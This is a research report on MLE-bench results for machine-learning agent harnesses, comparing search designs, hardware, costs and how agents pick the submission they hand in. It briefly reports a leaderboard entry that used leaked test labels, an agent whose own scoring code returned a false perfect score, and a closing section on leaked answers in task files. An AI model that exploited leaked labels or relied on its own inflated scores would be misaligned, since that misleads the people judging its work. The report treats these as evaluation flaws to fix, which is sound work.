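The best any-medal rate on MLE-bench's public leaderboard rose from 17.1% in October 2024 to 77.8% in February 2026. The leaderboard marks the 77.8% entry because its developers reported using leaked test labels. The two best unmarked entries both scored 61.3%. Over those 16 months, developers changed both the language models and the harnesses around them, so the rise alone doesn't show which mattered more.

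### The leaderboard to February 2026

These are some of the entries that Chan and colleagues list in the benchmark's code repository. All of them cover the full 75 competitions.

| Date | Harness | Backbone | Hours per run | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 24 | 22.4% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.6% |
| Sept 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 35.1% |
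| Oct 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 43.6% |
| Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 24 | 56.4% |
| Dec 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 59.6% |
| Jan 2026 | PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 61.3% |
| Feb 2026 | Disarray (leakage mark) | Four models from three companies | 24 | 77.8% |
| Feb 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 61.3% |

The leaderboard's best evidence that harnesses matter comes from a few pairs of entries that use the same model. With o1-preview, R&D-Agent scored five points higher than AIDE. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second version of Famou-Agent scored 16 points higher than the first, less than three months later.

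Other comparisons suggest that the model and the running time matter too. R&D-Agent's score rose from 22.4% with o1-preview to 30.2% with o3 and GPT-4.1 together. PiEvolve scored 52.0% in 12 hours and 61.3% in 24.

None of these pairs is a controlled experiment. Developers can change a harness without renaming it, and the leaderboard has no column for hardware. Developers can also see how each version scores on the 75 competitions and revise it accordingly, which could raise the score without making the harness better at new tasks.

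### Later results under different conditions

*ScienceFlow* (2026), from a team at Huawei, reports 70.2% on the full benchmark with DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, a cheap model. Each run had 24 hours and up to two GPUs. The team estimates a score of 63.6% with one GPU, apparently by dropping the medals from six competitions that had used two, so real runs on one GPU might do better. For comparison, the team lists 65.3% for MLEvolve with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 12 hours.

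*From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports 60 medals in 75 competitions, or 80.0%, for PRAXIST, a harness from the company Sapient Intelligence. PRAXIST runs groups of agents in rounds and passes on what the agents learned in each round. The comparison system, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.8, won 55 medals, or 73.3%.

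The totals are whole numbers of medals, which suggests one run per competition. A lead of five medals could then be mostly luck, although PRAXIST's 49 gold medals against 34 are harder to explain by luck. Claude Code, a general coding agent, used a strong model and scored higher than every specialised entry in the table except the one marked for leakage.

### How AIDE searches for a solution

AIDE set the 2024 record, and many later harnesses extend its method. It treats machine-learning engineering as a search through possible programs (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, *AIDE*, 2025). Each candidate solution is one complete Python script. AIDE stores the scripts and their validation scores in a tree and links each script to the one it came from.

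The search begins with drafts, and for each one the model outlines a plan, such as training a certain type of neural network, and writes a script to carry it out. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes a setup in which the model first writes five drafts, so the search has several different starting points.

If a script crashes, AIDE can prompt the model to debug it. The model receives the error message and repairs the code but keeps the general approach. A limit on successive repair attempts prevents a script the model can't fix from using up the whole run.

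AIDE can also ask the model to improve a script that works. It normally picks the one with the best validation score and asks for exactly one change, such as a different optimizer, so that it's easier to tell what made the score better or worse. In the version that Jiang and colleagues describe, AIDE improves a script only when every crashed script has been fixed or has reached the repair limit. The setup in *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* chooses at random between debugging and improving.

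At the end, AIDE chooses the script with the best validation score and hands in its predictions.

Suppose three of the five drafts work, with accuracies of 0.78, 0.81 and 0.84, and two crash. AIDE has the crashed scripts repaired, and one of them scores 0.86, so that script becomes the starting point for improvements. Rotating the training images raises the score to 0.88, so AIDE builds on that version. A larger network lowers it to 0.85, so AIDE returns to the 0.88 script and tries a different change. It never goes back to the 0.78 draft, even if that draft could have led to a better solution after several changes.

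With each request, the model gets the script to work on, a short summary of earlier attempts and a preview of the data. It doesn't get the whole history, which would have filled an early model's context window.

According to Jiang and colleagues, o1-preview won medals in 36.4% of attempts on MLE-bench Lite with the AIDE harness and 7.6% without it. AIDE also raised the share of attempts with valid submissions from 63.6% to 92.4%. A harness could therefore multiply a 2024 model's medal rate by almost five.

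### Giving newer models a shell

In October 2026, Brilliantov and colleagues tested whether newer models still need this kind of help. They rebuilt the common parts of machine-learning harnesses in one code base and tested them separately, with the same model, hardware and time limit. Most experiments used the model GLM 5.2 on 29 MLE-bench tasks.

The study first compared the two arrangements described at the start of this report, chat and direct access to a shell. In both, the model had up to six hours to produce one submission. Shell access had the largest effect in the study, and it greatly improved the results of two strong models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. With a shell, GLM 5.2 won a medal in 36.8% of individual sessions.

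Even Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, did better with a shell. The preview versions of DeepSeek V4 gained almost nothing from one, but the final versions clearly improved. Brilliantov and colleagues think this is because the final versions had much more training as coding agents. If so, the benefit of a shell depends more on whether a model has learned to use one than on its size. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't control how the models were trained.

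### Four search rules

A harness can also run several shell sessions and decide which earlier solution each new one should start from. Brilliantov and colleagues compared four rules over 24 hours:

| Rule | Where the next session starts | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | From the most recent solution | 64.7 |
| Greedy | From the solution with the best validation score | 66.2 |
| UCB1 | From a solution that balances a good score against few earlier attempts to improve it | 66.9 |
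| Best-of-N | From nothing, without seeing earlier solutions | 64.2 |

UCB1 is a standard method for deciding when to use a good option and when to explore others. In this study, each solution in a tree of *N* solutions had the value

rank / (N − 1) + 0.75 × √(ln(N + 1) / (children + 1))

where the rank runs from 0 for the worst to N − 1 for the best, and "children" is the number of sessions that have already started from that solution. The rank uses the best validation score among the solution and everything that grew out of it.

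Suppose there are 11 solutions, and four sessions have already started from the top-ranked one. Its value is about 1 + 0.53 = 1.53. A solution in the middle of the ranking that no session has started from has a value of 0.5 + 1.18 = 1.68, so the next session starts there.

The rules made little difference. UCB1 had the largest lead, 2.7 percentile points over Best-of-N, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6. The interval includes zero, so the lead could be chance, but a useful gain of several points is also possible. The intervals were calculated by resampling repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks, so they reflect random variation between runs but not how the results might change with other competitions.

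### One long session

The researchers then removed the search rule and let the model work in one session for the whole 24 hours, a setup they call Malena. The model decides what to try, when to start again and how many submissions to make. If it stops early, the harness prompts it to continue and gives the time left.

Malena gives the model the usual tools for files and commands, plus tools to register a submission with its validation score, check the hardware and remaining time, and run long jobs in the background.

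Malena won medals in 59.4% of runs on the 29 tasks (interval 54.8% to 63.9%). It beat all four search rules by 6.6 to 11.9 points, though the intervals for its leads over UCB1 and Greedy start just above zero. Its leads over those two rules in average percentile could be due to chance. Part of Malena's advantage may come from choosing its final submission more reliably, because the model can reuse the same validation data throughout the session.

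In one task, identifying individual whales from photographs, the model settled on a method within the first 17 of 80 recorded versions of its code. A network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a second step looked for the most similar known whales. The other 63 versions kept this method but changed parts of it, for example by using larger images or a different network. The model searched much as AIDE does, but it chose the changes itself and could reuse trained models and code.

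Even in this small harness, details affected the medal rate. Without the tools for checking time and running background jobs, Malena's medal rate fell from 59.4% to 50.6%. Removing only the background-job tools did not lower it, so the benefit seems to come from knowing the time. But automatic reminders of the time at four fixed points lowered the rate to 48.9%, perhaps because they distracted the model.

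A single session can also outgrow the context window. On ten hard tasks, the researchers cut GLM 5.2's window from a million tokens to 64,000, so the harness had to summarise the conversation about nine or ten times per run. The medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, but the intervals overlap widely, so the true loss could be smaller or larger.

### Adding more agents

Many harnesses divide the work among several agents. Brilliantov and colleagues tested this approach on 14 tasks that Kimi K3 could solve but Gemma could not. Malena alone won medals in 55.7% of runs.

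When the harness encouraged the model to delegate work to other agents, the medal rate was 45.2%. Three independent sessions on the same machine reached 52.4%. Neither drop was large enough to rule out chance. When the three sessions could also send each other messages, the rate fell to 33.3%, a drop clearly too large to be due to chance.

The three sessions shared one GPU and may have slowed each other down, so the result may not hold when each agent has its own hardware. The researchers also tested only simple ways to coordinate the agents and left more sophisticated ones to future work.

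### Malena against four published harnesses

Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four harnesses that other groups had built, using the same models and hardware, with 24 hours per run. MLEvolve extends AIDE's tree search by combining ideas from different branches and looking up similar past attempts. AiScientist keeps its code and experiment notes in files, and the model calls tools to analyse data, write code or start a helper. In Arbor, one agent manages a tree of ideas and others test them. ScienceFlow saves whole workspaces so it can return to an earlier one.

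The comparison used 30 tasks, after the researchers had repaired four with faulty data. These are the any-medal rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Backbone | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% (55.6–64.4) | 60.0% (56.7–63.3) | 52.2% (46.7–57.8) | 50.0% (46.7–54.4) | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% (58.3–66.7) | 45.8% (41.7–50.0) | 47.1% (42.3–52.2) | 39.2% (35.0–42.5) | 24.4% (18.9–30.0) |
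| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% (37.8–51.1) | 50.0% (45.6–54.4) | 45.6% (40.0–51.1) | 26.7% (21.1–32.2) | 34.4% (28.9–40.0) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% (14.4–21.1) | – | 20.0% (15.6–24.4) | 22.2% (17.8–26.7) | – |

With GLM 5.2, Malena scored 62.5% and AiScientist, the best of the other harnesses, scored 47.1%, a difference of 15.4 points (interval 8.7 to 21.9). With Kimi K3, Malena tied with Arbor on medals and had a somewhat better average percentile. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor scored higher than Malena, but the difference could be due to chance.

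The exception is Gemma, the weakest model. With Gemma, MLEvolve's average percentile was clearly higher than Malena's, at 42.9 against 32.4. MLEvolve also won more medals, though that difference could be due to chance. A fixed search procedure seems to help a model that can't organise the work well by itself.

Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that elaborate harnesses add little to a strong model. The table supports this, but the choice of harness still mattered. The medal rate ranged from 24.4% to 62.5% across harnesses with GLM 5.2, and from 17.8% to 62.5% across models with the Malena harness. The harness can even change which model looks better, since GLM 5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Flash by 18 points in Malena but lost to it in Arbor.

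### Were the other harnesses at their best?

Malena is the researchers' own system, so they may have set it up better than the others. To reduce this risk, they repaired compatibility faults in MLEvolve and ScienceFlow and tried different settings for three of the four harnesses.

In one of these trials, on ten tasks, MLEvolve with DeepSeek V4 Flash won no medals at maximum reasoning effort but won medals in 25.0% of runs at medium effort. Shorter reasoning let the harness try about 63 solutions per run instead of 18. The main comparison used medium effort for that model but maximum effort for the others, so MLEvolve's scores with those models may be too low.

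ScienceFlow's results are harder to explain. Huawei's team reports a medal rate of about 70% with the preview version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, while Brilliantov and colleagues got 34.4% with the final version. The choice of competitions doesn't explain the gap, because the Huawei team's task-by-task results work out to 69–73% on the 30 that Brilliantov and colleagues used.

The two results may count successes differently. One of *ScienceFlow*'s experiments counts a competition as a success if any solution reaches a medal. The Lite score in that experiment is identical to the one in the paper's main results, so the main results may use the same rule. But applying that rule to the outside result raises it only to 40.0%. The second GPU and the repaired tasks could explain some of the remaining gap. The higher score is weak evidence for ScienceFlow's design until someone reproduces it under matched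 conditions.

The study by Brilliantov and colleagues also has limits. They had the resources for only three or four 24-hour runs per task in most experiments. They tested only models with downloadable weights, so the study doesn't include the leading Claude, GPT or Gemini models.

### A check on NatureBench

MLE-bench's competitions are old and public, so the researchers repeated part of the comparison on 40 tasks from NatureBench, the benchmark built from Nature-family papers. An agent succeeded if it beat the published result by a set margin.

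| Backbone | Malena | AiScientist | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 21.7% (15.0–27.5) | 17.5% (12.5–22.5) | 10.8% (7.5–15.0) |
| Kimi K3 | 26.7% (20.0–32.5) | 27.1% (20.0–35.0) | 11.7% (7.5–15.0) |

Malena and AiScientist did about equally well, and MLEvolve did worse. Again, the more elaborate harnesses brought no clear gain.

However, the scoring differs from MLE-bench's. Agents had eight hours and could request their score on the test data as often as they liked. The best score counted, so more requests meant more chances to succeed. Agents typically made 16 requests per run with Malena, 18 with AiScientist and eight with MLEvolve. Some of MLEvolve's deficit could therefore come from making fewer attempts.

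### What the runs cost

A 24-hour run of Malena with GLM 5.2 cost about $12 in model fees, compared with about $2 for AiScientist. A single long session is more expensive because the harness sends the growing conversation back to the model at every step. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and the researchers assumed a 90% discount. Without that discount, Malena would cost considerably more.

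The hardware usually costs more than the model. Brilliantov and colleagues estimate that renting their GPU for 24 hours costs between $24 and $85. At those prices, three runs of Malena on all 75 competitions would cost roughly $8,000 to $22,000. Using AiScientist instead would save only about $2,300.

With an expensive model, the balance reverses. Li and colleagues recorded $38,370 in model fees for Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on the 75 competitions, about $512 each. PRAXIST cost $3,054, about $41 each. Even if PRAXIST's lead in medals was luck, a harness that matches a strong coding agent at about a twelfth of the cost is useful.

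Cheap models can make the fees almost negligible. ScienceFlow's fees averaged less than $5 in every competition, although for runs that won a medal, this counts only the cost up to the first one. In early 2024, AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo mostly cost less than $1.50 per competition, so better results haven't always required higher model fees.

### Where a harness still helps

Gemma's results with MLEvolve fit with other evidence that weaker models depend more on their harness. *EverydayBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday digital work rather than machine learning. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the pass rate was 32.5% in OpenAI's Codex and 13.0% in another coding harness, Qwen Code. With GPT-6 Sol, which scored higher in both, the rates were 39.0% and 32.5%, so the gap between the harnesses fell from 19.5 points to 6.5.

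Huawei's team also tested ScienceFlow with parts removed. On MLE-bench Lite, the full system reached 80.3%. It reached 66.7% without the part that decides whether to continue or return to a saved workspace, and 69.7% without the part that controls which programs may use the hardware. Both parts seem to help, at least with the preview version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. In experiments by Brilliantov and colleagues, the preview versions of DeepSeek V4 were the models that gained almost nothing from a shell, so they may need more direction.

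But removing a part from a complex harness differs from replacing the whole harness with a simple one. The rest of ScienceFlow may rely on the missing part, so removing it can hurt performance more than the part itself helps. Comparing ScienceFlow with Malena on the same model and tasks avoids this problem.

Extra tools and instructions can also improve a strong model's results in short sessions. Brilliantov and colleagues gave GLM 5.2 a bundle of additions in six-hour sessions, including a search tool for pretrained models, validation rules and encouragement to delegate. The medal rate rose from 36.8% to 41.8%, clearly more than chance would explain. They found no such gain from the additions they tried in Malena's longer sessions.

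### Training the model instead

If a strong model can organise the work itself, developers can try to teach that skill to a smaller one. MLE-Dojo provides interactive machine-learning tasks for this purpose, while SandMLE, the training sandbox mentioned earlier, uses artificial tasks. The main obstacle is computing time, since a thousand practice runs of 24 hours each would take 24,000 GPU-hours.

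In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. Several of the researchers had also helped build the fixed search rules in MLEvolve, and they moved away from such rules in this project.

The researchers used a group of agents to turn old Kaggle competitions into training tasks with hidden test labels, and people reviewed the results. The model first learned to imitate records of stronger agents working on the new tasks, on MLE-Dojo and on problems from scientific papers. If an agent had found a good solution and then made it much worse, the researchers cut the record off near the best submission so the model wouldn't learn from the decline.

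The model then practised by reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward for good results and learns to repeat the decisions that led to them. Waiting until the end of a run would make this slow. Du and colleagues instead gave a reward after each experiment and applied it to every decision since the previous one:

| Result of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| The model's code causes an error | −1.0 |
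| No error, but no submission that can be scored | −0.6 |
| Valid submission without a medal | −0.4 |
| Bronze or silver medal | 1.0 |
| Gold medal | 2.0 |

A valid submission also gets 0.2 more if it improves on the previous one and 0.2 less if it is worse. Suppose the model's first program crashes, its second earns no medal, its third is better but still earns none, and its fourth wins bronze. The rewards are −1.0, −0.4, −0.2 and 1.2. Crossing the medal threshold raises the reward far more than any improvement below it, so the training directly rewards what MLE-bench measures.

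Du and colleagues tested the result on MLE-bench Lite, with 12 hours per run. They used their own harness, which leaves the search to the model, and in most cases they also used Claude Code or Codex.

| Model | Du and colleagues' harness | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before training | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| MLExpert, after training | 72.7% | 69.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
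| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% |

Training raised the medal rate by 35 points in the harness used for training and by 27 points in Claude Code, so most of the gain carried over to a different harness. Across the nine models with results in both columns, including four not shown here, switching harnesses changed the score by at most 14 points, and neither type was consistently better.

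The training excluded tasks that overlap with MLE-bench but still used many Kaggle competitions with the same kind of goal and grading. Du and colleagues also report gains on ten NatureBench tasks and on improving algorithms, so the model learned something more general than how to win Kaggle medals.

The apparent tie with Kimi K3 is less certain than the gain from training. Lite has only 22 competitions, so one medal changes a score by 4.5 points, and each larger model's score could have come from a single run.

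## AIRA2: how agents choose which submission to hand in

An agent may write dozens of working solutions in a 24-hour run, but the benchmark grades only the one it hands in. The agent can't see test scores, so it usually hands in the solution with the best validation score, though another would often have scored higher on the test. Meta designed AIRA2, a harness it released in March 2026, partly to make this choice more reliable.

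### Why the best validation score is too high

A validation score comes from a limited number of examples, so it depends partly on which examples were drawn. If a model's true accuracy is 0.90 and the agent tests it on 3,600 examples, the measured accuracy varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 3,600), or 0.005.

Now suppose the agent has 20 such models, all equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed. The highest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score overstates that model's accuracy by an average of 1.87 × 0.005, or about 0.009. The model scores about 0.909 but has an accuracy of 0.900 on new data. With 100 models, the overestimate would be about 0.013.

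This does no harm if the models are equally good, but it matters when luck hides a real difference. For example, if one of the 20 models has a true accuracy of 0.905, it gets the best validation score only about 23% of the time.

The ranking is more reliable when an agent tests all its models on the same examples, because an unusually hard sample lowers every score. But many harnesses let each script make its own random split. Scripts can also contain mistakes that distort scores far more than chance does, such as putting images of the same patient in both the training and validation data. This inflates the script's score, so the agent may choose it over better solutions that were scored correctly.

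Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, compared pairs of solutions from a set of 895 that the harnesses AIDE and AutoMind had produced for 26 MLE-bench tasks. The solution with the better validation score also had the better test score 72.2% of the time. A language model that read the code and a report on the data, without running anything, picked the better solution 61.5% of the time. The researchers had removed ambiguous pairs, so validation scores are probably less reliable for choosing between closely matched solutions.

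### AIRA-dojo's test with the hidden scores

The *selection gap* is the difference between the test scores of the submission an agent chose and the best one it produced. It differs from the gap between one solution's validation and test scores. If every validation score is too high by 0.02, the ranking is still right and the selection gap is zero.

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured this gap on MLE-bench Lite in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. They built AIRA-dojo, a framework for comparing search methods, and ran most of their agents with the model DeepSeek R1. Each run had 24 hours and one H200 GPU. The harness ranked solutions by five-fold cross-validation, in which a script divides the labelled data into five parts and trains five models, each leaving out a different part. It tests each model on the part left out, then averages the five scores.

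The researchers then calculated that the medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the search method, if the agents had handed in the solution with the best test score from each run. By comparison, all their improvements to the prompts and the search raised the best medal rate by about 8 points, from 39.6% to 47.7%.

Without the hidden labels, even a perfect selection method would recover only part of the 9 to 13 points, because the best test score is partly due to luck. Among 20 equally good solutions, one will look best on the test data by chance, and the agent couldn't identify it from anything it sees during the run. Luck has a larger effect when the test set is small, as with MLE-bench's 64 bird recordings.

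### How AIRA2 works

Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave AIRA2 eight workers that improve a shared pool of solutions in parallel. Each worker is an agent with a shell and a notebook that keep their state between commands. In AIDE and AIRA-dojo, the model instead writes a whole script in one reply.

Every worker has its own container and H200 GPU. When a worker finishes a job, the harness immediately gives it another, so fast workers never wait for slow ones. The job is normally to improve one earlier solution, but 15% of the time it is to combine two.

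The harness picks earlier solutions at random, favouring those with high scores. In a pool of *N* solutions, the chance of picking a given solution is proportional to (N − rank + 1)⁵, where the best solution has rank 1. With ten solutions, the best has a 45% chance, the second 27% and the third 15%.

Because a lower-ranked solution still has a chance of being selected, the harness can return to a good idea that a worker carried out badly. In a competition on predicting molecular properties, one worker added a second prediction task to a neural network, and the score fell. The next worker found from the logs that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed. It trained a larger model for longer and scored well enough for bronze. Later changes, including a way of preparing the data from a much weaker solution, raised the result to gold.

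The researchers call their evaluation protocol Hidden Consistent Evaluation. Before the search begins, the harness divides the labelled data once, at random, and uses the same split in every run:

| Share of the data | Purpose | What the workers see |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Training models | Examples and labels |
| 10% | Scoring solutions during the search | The score, but no labels |
| 10% | Choosing the final submission | Neither the score nor the labels |

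A separate container calculates the scores, so the workers never report their own. When the search ends, the harness hands in the solution with the best score on the last 10%. It doesn't retrain that solution on all the labelled data, so the final model is trained on only 80% of it.

A bug in one competition shows why the workers shouldn't score their own solutions. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. An agent stored the correct answers as text, but its scoring code was written for numbers. The scoring function then returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. A harness that relied on this score would have kept the solution as its best for the rest of the run.

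### Results at 24 and 72 hours

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on MLE-bench-30, normally with three runs per task. They also tested versions with one part removed or reduced. The percentile is the average share of human entries that the submissions beat.

| Version | Percentile, 24 h | Percentile, 72 h | Any medal, 24 h | Any medal, 72 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 83.1 | 72.2% | 76.7% |
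| Full system, Gemini 3 Pro | 71.8 | 76.0 | 57.8% | 61.1% |
| Four GPUs | 71.2 | 76.5 | 55.6% | 62.2% |
| One GPU | 56.8 | 63.5 | 41.1% | 51.1% |
| Single replies instead of interactive workers | 68.6 | 73.7 | 52.2% | 60.0% |
| No evaluation protocol | 56.8 | 56.3 | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| Every attempt starts from nothing | 64.0 | 65.2 | 45.9% | 47.1% |

All the reduced versions use Gemini 3 Pro. The standard errors are about three to four points for the percentiles and around five for the medal rates, so small differences mean little. The medal rates in the last two rows imply 101 and 85 runs instead of the planned 90, so the tasks may be weighted slightly differently in those rows.

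Without the evaluation protocol, the agents made their own data splits and reported their own scores, as in AIDE and AIRA-dojo. This lowered the average percentile by 15 points at 24 hours and almost 20 at 72 hours. Unlike the full system, this version stopped improving after the first day.

However, the version without the protocol was already 16.5 points behind after three hours, so the protocol did more than prevent a slow decline. It seems to have helped mainly by avoiding bad submissions. At 24 hours, the two versions won gold about equally often, in 32.2% of runs with the protocol and 30.7% without it.

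Interactive workers mattered most early on. Replacing them with single replies lowered performance by 5.5 percentile points after three hours but only 2.3 after 72, a difference that could be chance. An agent that started every attempt from scratch on eight GPUs did little better after 72 hours than one that built on earlier solutions with a single GPU.

### What eight GPUs do to the comparison

A 24-hour run of AIRA2 uses 192 GPU-hours, while most of the harnesses in the researchers' comparison used 24. These are some of the 24-hour results on MLE-bench-30:

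| Harness | Backbone | GPUs | Percentile | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 81.5 | 72.2% |
| CobraAgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash | 1 | 72.7 | 78.9% |
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 71.8 | 57.8% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 64.1 | 57.8% |
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56.8 | 41.1% |

AIRA2 had the highest average percentile, but CobraAgent, from the company Dalpha, won more medals with an eighth of the GPUs. AIRA2 still won gold much more often, in 41.1% of runs compared with 16.7% for CobraAgent. After three hours, or 24 GPU-hours, AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro had about the same percentile as CobraAgent but a lower medal rate, 54.4%.

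With one GPU and Gemini 3 Pro, AIRA2 did worse than MLEvolve on both measures, so its high position depends heavily on the extra hardware. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed it for a lot of computing power and that it may not suit a single GPU. AIRA2 also gives up a fifth of the training data, which the other harnesses can use.

More GPUs bring smaller and smaller gains. From the runs with Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers fitted this formula for the average percentile after *t* hours with *N* GPUs:

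percentile = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1)

For a 24-hour run, the formula predicts a percentile of about 57 with one GPU and 74 with eight, close to the measured 56.8 and 71.8. For a fixed budget of *C* GPU-hours, it predicts the best result with √(2.631C / 4.854) GPUs, rounded to a whole number. With 24 GPU-hours, that means four GPUs for six hours each, and the predicted percentile is about four points higher than with one GPU for 24 hours. The researchers say the advantage of running workers in parallel is specific to AIRA2's design, so the rule may not apply to other harnesses.

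### Overfitting or noise?

Toledo and colleagues had called the gap between choosing a submission by validation score and choosing it by test score "systematic overfitting", meaning that an agent that keeps improving the same validation score gradually finds solutions that suit the validation examples but not new ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on AIRA-dojo, concluded that the gap came mostly from noise in the evaluation.

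They reasoned that if AIRA2 were overfitting to its search data, the solutions with the best search scores should get worse on the test data during the run. Instead, those solutions' test results kept improving for 72 hours. Choosing by the search score was also almost as good as choosing by the score on the separate 10%. At 24 hours, the chosen submissions scored about four percentile points below the best ones AIRA2 had produced, and by 72 hours the gap was slightly smaller.

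This is good evidence that AIRA2 could reuse one fixed set of hidden labels for three days without much harm. It also suggests that the last 10% of the data did little to improve the final choice and might have been more useful for training.

The evidence doesn't show that noise caused the whole problem in earlier harnesses. AIRA2 uses "noise" to cover lucky splits, bugs in scoring code and scores that the harness misread. A bug that always gives a perfect score isn't random, and averaging over more data wouldn't fix it. The protocol removes all these problems together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered.

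The protocol also hides the labels. An agent that can see its validation labels can fit its solution to them, for example by trying many ways of weighting several models' predictions and keeping the one that scores best. AIRA2's workers couldn't do this with the search data. Running AIRA2 with a fixed split but visible labels would show whether fixing the split or hiding the labels matters more. The disagreement is also partly about terminology, since many statisticians would call picking the luckiest of many validation scores a form of overfitting.

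A later experiment with AIRA-dojo supports the view that validation scores can guide a search well. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), the model suggested 15 changes at each step, and the harness chose which to pursue. The final normalized score was 0.684 without guidance. It rose to 0.748 when the harness chose with perfect knowledge of the validation scores, and was only slightly higher, at 0.759, with perfect knowledge of the test scores. Language models trained or prompted to predict the better suggestion reached 0.711 and 0.729.

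AIRA2's fixed split divides the data at random, which suits MLE-bench but not tasks like the Reddit competition described earlier, where the test data contain new rules. Someone also has to prepare the split for each task before the agent starts, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that agents could learn to do this themselves.

### Selection gaps in other harnesses

In October 2026, Brilliantov and colleagues measured selection gaps in their comparison of search rules with GLM 5.2. The figures are average percentiles on 29 tasks after 24 hours:

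| Method | Submission chosen | Best submission produced | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malena (one long session) | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Best-of-N (independent attempts) | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

Malena and the independent attempts produced almost equally good solutions. Nearly all of Malena's five-point lead came from choosing better among them.

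Brilliantov and colleagues think this may be because a single session can reuse its validation data, while independent sessions each design their own split. A solution that scores 0.91 on an easy split may be worse than one that scores 0.90 on a hard split. They haven't tested this explanation. Another possibility is that a long session mostly produces variations on one solution, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. A small gap isn't an advantage if all the solutions are mediocre. Chain's gap was almost as small as Malena's, but its submissions were nearly five points worse.

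The researchers tried three ways to shrink the gap for independent attempts, with 12 hours per run:

| Method | Submission chosen | Best submission produced | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict validation rules in the prompt | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| A shared simple solution and validation method to start from | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |
| Hidden validation labels on a fixed split | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |

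None clearly improved the agents' submissions. The shared starting point had the smallest gap, but largely because the best solutions were worse. Strict rules may have helped slightly, but the difference is well within the uncertainty.

The hidden split resembles AIRA2's protocol but brought no gain here. One likely reason is that these attempts were independent, so a misleading score could affect only the final choice. In AIRA2, scores also determine which solutions the workers build on, so one misleading score can misdirect much of the run. The two studies also used different models, and in both, holding back data for the hidden split left less for training.

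Bad choices also explain about two thirds of the drop in medal rate when parallel sessions could exchange messages. The medal rate was 22 points lower than with a single session. If the harness had always picked the best submission, it would have been only about 7 points lower, at 53.0% instead of 60.4%.

The selection gap varies just as much among published harnesses. With GLM 5.2, it was about one percentile point for AiScientist, which has the model compare its candidates before submitting, and 10.6 points for MLEvolve, which uses a language model to read validation scores from the programs' output and submits the solution with the best one. With Kimi K3, Malena's medal rate was ten points higher than MLEvolve's. If both had always submitted their best solution, Malena would have won medals in 65.6% of runs and MLEvolve in 63.3%, so most of Malena's lead with that model came from its choice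 of submission.

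## Leaked answers and remembered solutions in MLE-bench

Agents choose badly among their submissions partly because they can't see the test labels, but sometimes they have access to the labels or to something almost as useful. The answers may be in the task's files, the harness may pass on test scores or a competition's winning solution, or the model may have learned the solution in training. Problems with the files or the harness are called leakage, and a developer can fix them by deleting a file or blocking web search. Solutions learned in training are called contamination, and a developer who uses somebody else's model can do very little about them.

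### Answers in the task files

OpenAI keeps a list of known issues in MLE-bench's code repository. It covers eleven competitions, and only some of the faults help the agent:

| Fault | Competitions | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The data give away the test answers | Pizza requests, gesture recognition, smartphone positioning, kidney imaging | A perfect or nearly perfect score is easy |
| The test set has too many kinds of label and shares speakers with the training data | Speech recognition | The first fault makes the task harder, the second easier |
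| Files or columns are missing or don't match | Chemistry, catheter X-rays, neutrino detection | The task is harder or difficult to set up |
| The top and median scores are almost equal | Toxic comments, two practice competitions with tables | Tiny differences decide medals |

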